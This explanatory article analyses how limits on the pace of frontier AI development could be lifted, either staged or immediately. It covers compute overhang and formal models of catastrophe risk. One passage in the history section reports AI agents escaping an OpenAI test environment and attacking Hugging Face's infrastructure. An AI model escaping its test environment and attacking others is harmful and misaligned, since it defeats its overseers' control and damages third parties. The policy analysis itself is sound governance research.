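# How Limits on the Pace of AI Development Could Be Lifted: Staged and Immediate Exits

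## What are limits on the pace of AI development, and in what ways can they end?

A pacing intervention is a rule or agreement that deliberately slows or stops capability gains in the most advanced AI systems. A pause is its strictest form. Most people who propose such a limit expect it to end, because a permanent one would also give up the benefits of stronger AI. Designing its end is a separate problem from designing its start. A limit can end on a single date or in steps, for every developer at once or for some before others, and with or without a way to reinstate it.

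### Frontier models and compute

These limits apply to frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Only a few companies build them, and above all they need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. According to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, developers use their chips to do research, train models and run finished models for customers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's model of a frontier company, Gan (2026) separates capability research, which makes models stronger, from safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. All these uses compete for the same chips, so compute used for customers or safety tests cannot advance the frontier. Several of the proposed limits work by changing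 how compute is divided among these uses.

At the three companies that Epoch AI examined, the final training runs that produce finished models made up a small share of what each company spent on compute for research and development.

AI models now do a growing part of the research that produces stronger models (automated AI research), so each improvement can speed up the next. In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that month that models could not yet build their successors without human involvement but might in the near future.

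### The main forms of limit

A pause forbids any improvement in frontier capability. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. Its simplest version of a pause requires companies to use all their compute for outside customers, which leaves none for training.

A cap on training compute limits how much computation a developer may use to train one model. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that this slows progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms still yield better models under the cap. Final training runs use a small share of research compute, so a cap on each run may leave most experiments unaffected.

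Minimum shares require a company to reserve part of its compute for particular uses. In an example from the AI Futures Project, at least 70 percent goes to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research whose results the company publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, compared with 50 percent in Gan's scenario of an unregulated company.

Another option is to bar developers from using a model in AI research until some time after its training ends, perhaps nine months. Amodei has proposed a milder version, in which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

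A risk ceiling caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. The AI Futures Project gives the example of 1 percent per company per month, which the group calls enormously high. Gan calculates that a 1 percent monthly risk adds up to about 11 percent over a year.

How a limit ends depends partly on its form. A nine-month age rule moves forward by itself, because the newest permitted model becomes a month newer every month. Under a risk ceiling, developers can speed up whenever assessors judge that the danger has fallen, without any change to the ceiling. A pause or a fixed cap does not adjust in this way, so somebody has to lift it or write its end into the rule. Finke thinks restrictions could in principle track risk closely enough to need no separate exit, but notes that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that developers could not game.

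### How pacing became a live proposal

Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023. The current debate began on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

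That same month, roughly 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, it was the first time a leading AI developer had verifiably lost control of one of its own models in a formal test. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, this incident and the speed of automated AI research. Amodei argued that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the extra time on safety work. The plan called for outside evaluators with employee-like access at each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. According to Associated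 Press' *The problem with slowing down AI*, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who backed the call along with Elon Musk, also said that progress would stay rapid, but slower than it could be.

No law or treaty yet limits the pace of frontier AI development. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, but he still rejected a general pause. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Bills are circulating in Congress, but Associated Press' *Beyond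 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas could pass. The companies cannot easily agree on limits among themselves either. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a private agreement to slow down as competitors restricting output, which US antitrust law may condemn whatever its purpose.

Existing restrictions are narrower. Fortune reported that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026, but this restricted particular models, not the pace of the field. Anthropic has also adopted a voluntary 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

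### Ways for a limit to end

Even that short delay has a planned end date, in January, which Anthropic will postpone if it is not satisfied with its own progress on safety and security. Limits on a whole industry could end in several ways, some of which can be combined.

The simplest way for a limit to end is to expire on a set date. START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, had a 15-year term that could be extended by five years. Finke rates a fixed term highly for precedent and for ease of verification, since anyone can check the date, but poorly for accuracy, since the limit can end whether or not the danger has passed. Developers who expect no renewal can also spend the final months preparing for a burst of work once the limit ends.

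Immediate repeal removes a limit by decision. A legislature can repeal its own law, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to a treaty to end it at any time if they all consent. Repeal and expiry can both produce an immediate exit, in which all restrictions end on the same date. Developers can see an expiry date years ahead and order chips to match, while a repeal may surprise them.

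In a staged exit, the limit loosens in steps. A compute cap suits this approach because it can simply be raised, and Finke pictures an agreement ending through a series of gradual increases. A limit can also be lifted for some activities, developers or countries before others.

Some limits are temporary measures that end when permanent rules replace them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill of this type in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), development of the most advanced systems would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, after which such systems would need federal approval before deployment. A separate ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The AI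 Futures Project also treats a pause as temporary, lasting until minimum shares or a similar measure can replace it. This kind of exit may feel like a modest change to developers, because one restriction replaces another.

A limit can also end unplanned, when a party withdraws, a rival outside the agreement catches up, or enforcement fails. The AI Futures Project worries that in this case the overhang, the unused potential for progress that builds up under a limit, could lead to very fast development once a deal dissolves.

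Finke names two kinds of condition for the planned cases. A relaxation condition must hold before the limit loosens by a step. A termination condition, once met, ends the agreement for good. Finke counts it as a special case of a relaxation condition, since raising a cap far enough amounts to abolishing it. The distinction is useful because termination requires more confidence. An assessor who approves one step needs to judge only the next range of models, whereas one who approves termination is vouching for everything that developers might build afterwards.

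Finke also observes that how to weaken or end such an agreement has received little attention because early authors concentrated on the restrictions themselves, and reports that some people see the lack of consensus on exit as a barrier to any agreement. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for declaring that the treaty had achieved its purpose and was void. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

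### Exit parameters

An exit parameter is a setting that determines how a limit ends. The table lists seven and applies each to an invented case in which a group of governments caps every training run at 10^28 operations (single arithmetic steps) from January 2028, and the exit begins in January 2030. The largest publicly known run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 produced xAI's Grok 4, and the cap is twenty times the size of that run.

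| Exit parameter | What it settles | Immediate exit | Staged exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which activities, developers and countries go free | All runs by all developers | Developers with outside evaluators first, the others one step later |
| Conditions | The evidence required | None beyond the date | Assessors confirm before each step that current models meet agreed safety tests |
| Step size | How much goes at once | The whole cap | The cap triples |
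| Hold period | The minimum time at one stage | None | Six months |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides | The cap lapses | The cap stays where it is |
| Who decides | The body with authority over the exit | The governments, once, when they write the agreement | A joint agency, at every step |
| Re-tightening | How a restriction can return | A new agreement | The agency restores the previous level after a serious incident |

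Existing proposals differ on what happens to a limit if nobody acts, which is easy to overlook. Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years by default. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and if the parties could not accept them, they might agree to extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause stays in place until the department has written its rules. Deadlock therefore benefits different parties under each proposal. A state that wants to be free of Finke's agreement need only withhold its consent, while an opponent of AI development could prolong the Sanders–Casar pause by obstructing the rule-writers.

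The proposals differ widely on who decides. Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions, so that the new organisation cannot impose terms that are too lax or too strict. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the 60-to-90-day wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In Anthropic's present delay, the company itself decides. Less thought has gone into tightening limits again, though the AI Futures Project wants governments to keep adjusting minimum shares as they measure capabilities, and would raise or lower the risk ceiling depending on what China does.

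The effect of a staged exit depends on the step size, the hold period and the growth of compute together. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that without the cap the largest runs would have started 2028 at 10^28 operations and continued to grow at that rate. By January 2030 they would be 25 times as large. An immediate exit allows a developer with enough chips to start a run of that size on the first day. In the staged version, the cap triples in January 2030, again in July and again in January 2031, when it reaches 27 times its original level. Without a limit, the largest runs would by then be 125 times their 2028 size. Tripling every six months outpaces fivefold annual growth, so the cap would catch up in January 2034, but only if developers passed every review at the first attempt. With a hold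 period of a year, it would never catch up, because the cap would grow threefold a year while the unrestricted trend grew fivefold, and developers would fall further below that trend with each release.

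## What builds up while AI development is held back?

A ban on training stronger models does not restrict most of the inputs needed to train them. Factories keep making chips, engineers design better ones, researchers find more efficient algorithms and assemble better data, and investors keep supplying money. When the ban ends, developers can combine these gains, so their first new model may be far larger or more efficient than the last one before the ban. A larger buildup, or overhang, allows a larger jump in capability in a single step.

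### How fast the ingredients grow

Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months, so it would quadruple over a 12-month pause. That rate is about right for a leading company. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The rate is high for the world as a whole, where capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

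Extra spending accounts for more of this growth than better chips do. But chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a developer on a fixed budget could buy about 50 percent more compute after waiting a year.

Better algorithms and data act like extra chips because they reduce the training compute that a given capability requires. A widely used estimate from 2024 puts the reduction at threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute grew fourfold during a one-year pause and software kept improving at its usual rate, the combined gain would be 12-fold using the threefold estimate and 40-fold using the tenfold one. A pause that also stopped most experiments would slow software progress, and the combined gain would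 be closer to fourfold.

Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so a developer with four times the compute moves only twice as fast. A developer that starts a year late could instead follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute rather than one half, and use the difference for safety research or customers.

### What each form of limit holds down

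The contents of the overhang depend on the rule that produced it.

| Limit | Chips | Algorithms and data | What developers gain when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | Keep growing | Slow down at the paused companies, continue elsewhere | Much more research compute, plus any unused software advances |
| Cap on each training run | Keep growing | Keep improving, and go straight into the permitted models | Larger runs |
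| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Keep growing | Slow down sharply, then recover as compute grows | A larger share for capability research |
| Nine-month wait before a model may do AI research | Keep growing | Improve with help from older models | Research help from models up to nine months newer |
| Risk ceiling | Keep growing | Slow down while the ceiling binds | Little, if assessed risk has already fallen |
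| Ban on new data centres and chip factories | Stop growing | Keep improving | Permission to start building |

Under a training cap, developers use most software advances as they find them, so the overhang consists mainly of chips. Under a pause, unused software advances accumulate along with the chips.

A rule that reserves a minimum share of compute for other uses limits capability research less as total compute grows. Cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to 5 percent is at first a tenfold cut. But if total compute doubles every six months, 5 percent provides as much compute after about 20 months as 50 percent did at the start. Lifting the rule then would still multiply the compute for capability research by ten at once if its share returned to 50 percent.

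In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero proposes capping each company's total research compute, because most algorithmic progress comes from experiments outside the final training runs. A training cap would remain only as a backstop. This would limit algorithmic progress as well as model size, but chips would still accumulate in data centres that serve customers. Developers could use those chips for research once the cap ended, unless they were inference-only chips, which cannot train models. A moratorium on data centres would stop the accumulation, but Calero rejects it because it would restrict ordinary use of AI as much as training.

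### Why a short pause may add little useful time

Preparation time is worth most in what Calero calls the "critical window", the range of capability just below a dangerous level. In this window, safety researchers can experiment on models that closely resemble the dangerous ones and get the most help from AI in doing so. A slowdown is useful to the extent that it adds working time there.

A six-month pause that ends before the window opens adds no time inside it. The pause delays all progress by six months, and developers then cross the window at the usual speed. In practice they would cross it faster, because the overhang lets progress "snap back" towards the path it would otherwise have followed. Researchers therefore gain time when they know least about the danger and lose some when they know most. According to Calero, the loss is greater if the pause was long or severe, and smaller if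 the window is far enough ahead for the overhang to run out first.

Calero's curves are illustrations, not fits to data, but Gan's assumptions about compute allow a rough check. Take a range of capability that developers would normally need a year to cross. After a six-month pause they have twice the compute, and they cross it in a little over nine months. If the pause ended just before the window, it has cost nearly three months of useful time. If it began just inside, developers spend about 15 months in the window instead of 12, a gain of roughly three. The same pause helps or hurts depending on where the window lies, and nobody knows where that is. (The check leaves out software progress during the pause, which would make the crossing faster still.)

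Calero therefore prefers a cap that rises slowly and stays in place until developers are through the window. Such a cap uses up some of the overhang as it rises and needs less precise timing. Calero adds that a full pause could still be right if harm arrives abruptly at some level of capability, there are no good warning signs, or the necessary preparation takes more time than any slowdown could provide.

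### Why a growing overhang strains a limit

The overhang also affects whether the limit lasts until the preparations are complete. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to try to reach the forbidden level. The reward for cheating grows too, since a developer that breaks the limit can jump further ahead. Calero thinks this could eventually make enforcement impossible. Governments would then have to let capability rise faster or start restricting chip factories and published research, at great cost.

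*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly improvement at about 1.3-fold for hardware performance per dollar and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. Together, these gains cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability almost fourfold a year, so a training run that cost $1 billion when an agreement began would cost about $66 million two years later. Inspectors who at first needed to watch only the largest data centres would then have to watch many smaller ones too.

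Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk and works at Anthropic, makes a similar calculation for a secret project. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate while the leading developer paused, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow in a real pause because fewer people would work on capabilities and less compute would be available for experiments. He thinks restrictions on compute could probably hold for at least a few years, though pauses lasting decades look much more doubtful.

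Compute growth alone can undermine an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, even if both comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of compliance it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have more chips. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so deterring a breach would take more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These dates depend on invented national payoffs, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact month.

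### The "dry tinder" dispute

The fullest argument about overhang concerns Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposes in its scenario *AI 2040*. Under this plan, the United States and China agree to avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress driven by automated AI research. The aim is to reach superintelligence around 2040 instead of within a few years, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. From about 2030, the deal holds back software progress, but both countries keep building data centres.

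Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares letting compute grow while AI development is held back to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable structures. World compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than without Plan A, so one that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster and could be over in less than a day.

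Unused software adds to the danger. Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. Over the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough compute and software to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another might start one first.

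How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, Plan A could remove the shortage and so cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. The criticism therefore matters most to people who expect progress to be gradual by default, and less to those who are most worried about AI.

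These speeds are uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips won't speed up steps that take a fixed time, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce results. That is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure. Gan's square-root assumption is more cautious than the AI Futures Project's estimate, and gives a tenfold speed-up by 2033 and a hundredfold speed-up by 2040. Even under that assumption, a year's progress would take less than four days in 2040 if nothing else slowed it down.

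Plan A lets compute grow because raising capability through better software has its own dangers. Forethought grants that extra compute is probably the safer source of capability. With plenty of chips, developers can use very large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. Algorithms can also leak to secret projects, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. To address the danger from accumulated compute, Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed.

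Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards limiting chips first and letting software advance slowly. Governments that start this way can build more data centres later if they need them, whereas governments that build first would have to destroy valuable property to change course, which few would want to do. I find this argument persuasive only if governments can keep software from leaking in the meantime.

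### Does the overhang keep growing?

The arithmetic so far extends present trends through the limit, and there are three reasons to doubt that they would continue.

A long limit may weaken demand for chips. Manufacturers learn by producing in volume, so Calero expects that a five-year cap on research compute would slow hardware progress and make the overhang grow more slowly each year. Over five years, growth of 2.6-fold a year would multiply world compute by about 119, while growth of 1.5-fold would multiply it by less than eight. A one-year pause would have little of this effect, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and most of the capacity that opened during the pause would already have been under construction when it began. Demand would also fall less under limits that let companies keep selling AI services. Calero suggests that the overhang might disappear by itself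 if the limit lasted until progress ran into physical barriers.

Compute may also be too scarce to sit idle. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that outages and rationing spread during the shortage of spring 2026 and that chip prices rose nearly 50 percent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found a 40 percent rise in the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip. An overhang only requires chips that developers can move to other work, so it can exist even when no chips are idle. But when compute is scarce, moving it means taking it from customers who need it. If a pause had sent all compute to customers, a return to Gan's normal split would take 55 percent of it away from them. Developers with paying users would probably make this change gradually, unless they feared that a competitor would do it faster.

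The most important doubt is whether algorithms can improve much without large experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. At that scale, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. On a logarithmic scale, two changes made up 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Epoch AI cautions that the result extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude.

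If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a training cap holds back software progress as well as the size of training runs, but some of that progress is only postponed. Developers who already know a method that works better at scale will benefit as soon as the cap rises. Methods that nobody can discover without a large run would take longer, because developers would have to find and test them after the exit. Calero notes that training models to reason would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

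In a simple model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because new algorithms come from experiments. The model implies that halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It assumes that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion, so it cannot settle whether such an explosion is possible. *METR Time Horizons* provides contrary evidence on the role of compute: progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute, because companies found training methods that produced large gains from a small share of their compute.

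Data may explain some of that. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues from experience, without detailed measurements, that much of what forecasters credit to algorithms comes from better training data. Epoch AI finds this plausible and cites the billions of dollars companies spend on data, including practice tasks for models. People can write and check such tasks under almost any training cap. A cap affects synthetic data more, because developers often generate it with a larger model than the one they are training.

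## Is it riskier to lift a limit all at once or gradually?

An overhang lets developers advance faster after a limit ends than they would have at the same level of capability if there had been no limit. In formal models, this catch-up has opposing effects on risk, so it is not a clear reason to prefer a staged exit. It shortens the time people are exposed to each dangerous model, but it also leaves less time to learn how to make the next one safe. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how productive safety research is and how steeply danger rises with speed, and nobody has measured either.

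### Two kinds of hazard

Gan models a frontier company during a takeoff, the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. An unregulated company spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers, and it completes the takeoff in 18 months. Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and stronger models are better at research. Capability rises from 0.5 to 1 in the last three months.

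The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the danger has two sources. State hazard is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability in operation, so it adds up with time. Step hazard is the risk of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's model it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both hazards in the same proportion:

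hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × fraction of danger that safety knowledge has not removed

This knowledge lasts. A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

Adding up the monthly hazards gives a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 0.1 gives a probability of 9.5 percent, and an H of 1.386 gives 75 percent, the risk in Gan's scenario when nobody regulates the company.

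The scenario's numbers are judgments rather than estimates. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the 8.3 percent from the same group's view that a strict system of safety assessments would cut the risk to about 40 percent, and assumes that state and step hazard are equal at full speed. Gan also cites sources that put the danger far lower. A forecasting group gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 percent. The direction of each effect is therefore more informative than its size, and even the direction sometimes depends on an assumption.

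### An immediate return after an idle pause

Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period, then returns at once to spending half its compute on capability research. Suppose also that safety research achieves nothing, either during the pause or afterwards. (Gan rescales the hazards in this case so that the risk without a pause is still 75 percent.) The pause then changes the cumulative hazard in two ways:

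change in H = hazard added while waiting − hazard saved after resuming

The first term is the length of the pause multiplied by the state hazard of the company's current model. That model is fairly safe, with a hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the pause adds 0.0282.

The second term comes from catch-up. With four times the compute after the pause, the company restarts at twice the speed it would otherwise have had at that level. This advantage shrinks as the company makes up lost time, but the company is still about 35 percent faster at the end and finishes only 5.2 months late. It spends less time at every later level, which reduces state hazard by 0.201. Step hazard does not change, since the company takes the same steps. In total, the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 percent to just over 70.

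A year-long pause in which nobody learns anything, followed by a sudden release, leaves the world somewhat safer than no pause. This is because the company accepts many low-risk months early on and in return avoids a few high-risk weeks later. In this version of the scenario, the last model has a state hazard of 0.598 a month, about 250 times that of the first, so a whole year with the first model is as dangerous as a day and a half with the last.

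A pause lowers the risk only if it begins before month 12.8. The risk it avoids hardly depends on when it starts, but the risk added by waiting grows as the current model becomes more dangerous. After month 12.8 the added risk is larger, and a pause that begins at month 15 raises the overall risk by 7.7 percentage points.

The benefit is also smaller, or even reversed, under other assumptions. If the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points. If the risk without a pause is 10 percent and all hazards shrink in proportion, the reduction is about 1.2 points. If every model were equally dangerous, the pause would raise the risk, because the takeoff would last 5.2 months longer and there would be no especially dangerous period to get through faster.

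### A return at the old pace

The comparison so far is between a pause and no pause. To compare two ways of ending the same pause, Gan considers a "replay", in which the company follows its original path exactly a year late. Until the takeoff period ends, it puts 12.5 percent of its compute into capability research instead of 50. The replay is hardly a slow exit, since the compute used for capability research still grows eightfold over the 18 months, but it removes the catch-up.

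Gan finds that, if safety research works as the scenario assumes, an immediate return to the full research share leaves a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while a staged return by replay leaves 15 percent. In both cases, the company moves its capability-research compute into safety during the pause, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual.

The pauses in those two cases also start at different times, at month 1.5 before the immediate return and at month 0 before the replay. Gan's formula gives a risk of about 15.6 percent for a replay after a pause that starts at month 1.5, so the start date explains less than one of the five percentage points. Most of the gap comes from the time available for learning. After a pause at month 0, a company that replays its old path does another 18 months of safety research before it reaches the top level, compared with only about 11 months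 for one that returns at full strength.

The table puts all the pauses at month 1.5. The replay figures follow from Gan's formula.

| Policy | Risk if safety research achieves nothing | Risk if it works as in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| 12-month pause, then immediate return | 70% | 20% |
| 12-month pause, then replay | 76% | 16% |

The better exit depends on how productive safety research is. A replay gives up the chance to move quickly past the most dangerous models, so it is riskier if research achieves nothing, but productive research can remove more hazard than the extra months add. In the model, the two exits are equally risky when research is about 30 percent as productive as Gan assumes, which means that a month of research removes about 2.5 percent of later hazard. Only research done after the restart affects this threshold, because what the company learned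 during the pause protects it equally under either exit.

In the table, the choice of exit changes the risk by four to six points, while productive safety research changes it by 50 or more. A government that finds these numbers roughly plausible should probably work on how it uses a pause before it works on how to end one.

In the 15 percent case, customers get the compute that the replay frees. Gan also examines a stricter policy that puts all compute into safety research during the pause. The risk falls to 9 percent if safety research returns to its usual 5 percent share afterwards. It falls to 2 percent if safety research instead gets all the spare compute, but customers then get no service until the takeoff ends.

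A company can also spread the year of delay over the whole takeoff instead of pausing. Gan models this with minimum shares that hold capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and give 25 percent to safety. As total compute grows, this works like a steadily rising cap on capability research. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous. If safety research is productive, the risk is about 16 percent, compared with 20 percent for a pause followed by an immediate return. At half the assumed productivity, the two policies carry nearly the same risk, and at a quarter, the pause is better by more than five points. The policies also give safety research different amounts of compute at different times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Like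 the replay, though, it suggests that going slowly is worthwhile when people use the time to learn.

All these results assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help to make its successors safe. This assumption favours an immediate return, which reaches the final level nearly seven months before a replay does. If instead nobody learns anything and the last model stays as dangerous as it was on arrival, the extra months at the final level would add about 4 to the immediate return's cumulative hazard over any fixed period of years, about 20 times what the catch-up had saved.

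### How danger rises with speed

Gan's model also assumes that advancing twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month. The company then needs half as many months, so the total hazard stays the same and the faster pace of catch-up adds no risk of its own.

A more general rule shows how much depends on this. Let the hazard per month be k × v^p, where v is the speed of progress, k is a constant and p sets how strongly danger responds to speed. Crossing a capability interval of width D takes D/v months, so the cumulative hazard of crossing it is

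k × v^p × D/v = k × D × v^(p−1)

If an interval normally takes ten months and the hazard is 0.01 a month, the total hazard is 0.10. The next table shows what happens if developers cross the interval in five months.

| Value of p | Hazard per month at double speed | Total over five months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (speed has no effect on monthly hazard) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 (hazard rises in proportion to speed) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
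| 2 (hazard rises with the square of speed) | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The first case is state hazard, and the second is Gan's step hazard. In the third case, doubling the speed doubles the risk of the crossing.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) derive the same threshold for technology in general. In their model, without any policy response, acceleration lowers the total risk if new technologies are less dangerous when they arrive together than one after another (p below 1), raises it if they are more dangerous together (p above 1), and makes no difference if they are equally dangerous either way (p equal to 1).

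The third case reverses the surprising result for Gan's idle pause. If step hazard rose with the square of speed and matched Gan's values on the unregulated path, the pause and immediate return would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 2.7 points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The effect switches from lowering risk to raising it when p is about 1.6. A replay avoids this problem because it repeats the old speeds, and with p at 2 it would be about two points safer than an immediate return even if nobody learned anything.

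Testing gives one reason to think p is likely to exceed 1 for AI. Calero recommends limiting the growth rate of capability so that tests can catch dangerous abilities as they emerge. If assessors need three months to examine a model and developers produce a successor every two months, some steps will build on models that nobody has finished testing. Doubling the pace would then make steps more frequent and each one more dangerous.

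Some safeguards make it less risky to lift a limit all at once, because they cover any number of projects at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way. Protective equipment is different, because each laboratory needs its own. AI safety probably includes both kinds of safeguard. A good method for detecting deception might work on many models with little extra work, while a thorough investigation of one model takes skilled people away from investigating others.

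The risk also depends on how the government responds. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who balances safety against consumption optimally, faster progress leads the planner to spend more on safety. Once this spending has begun, a brief acceleration raises the total risk only if p exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1). Here β measures how strongly the hazard falls when society gives up consumption for safety, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If both are 2, the threshold is 3. They caution that their equation overstates how easily society can reduce several risks at once. It also assumes that the planner reacts immediately, whereas a catch-up in AI could be largely over before a legislature agreed on a response.

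### Does protection come from time or from progress?

The broader argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* favours moving faster. It assumes that each level of technology carries its own annual risk of catastrophe. If that risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, so moving faster cannot make it more likely. If the risk does eventually fall, moving faster makes the safe period arrive sooner. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high".

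This is a serious challenge to a slow exit, but it depends on what drives improvements in safety. The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner includes a counterexample in which safety tools and policies improve with time, regardless of progress in other technology. Accelerating the dangerous technologies then raises the risk, because they arrive before the protection does. In their example, a large enough acceleration reduces a positive chance of survival to zero.

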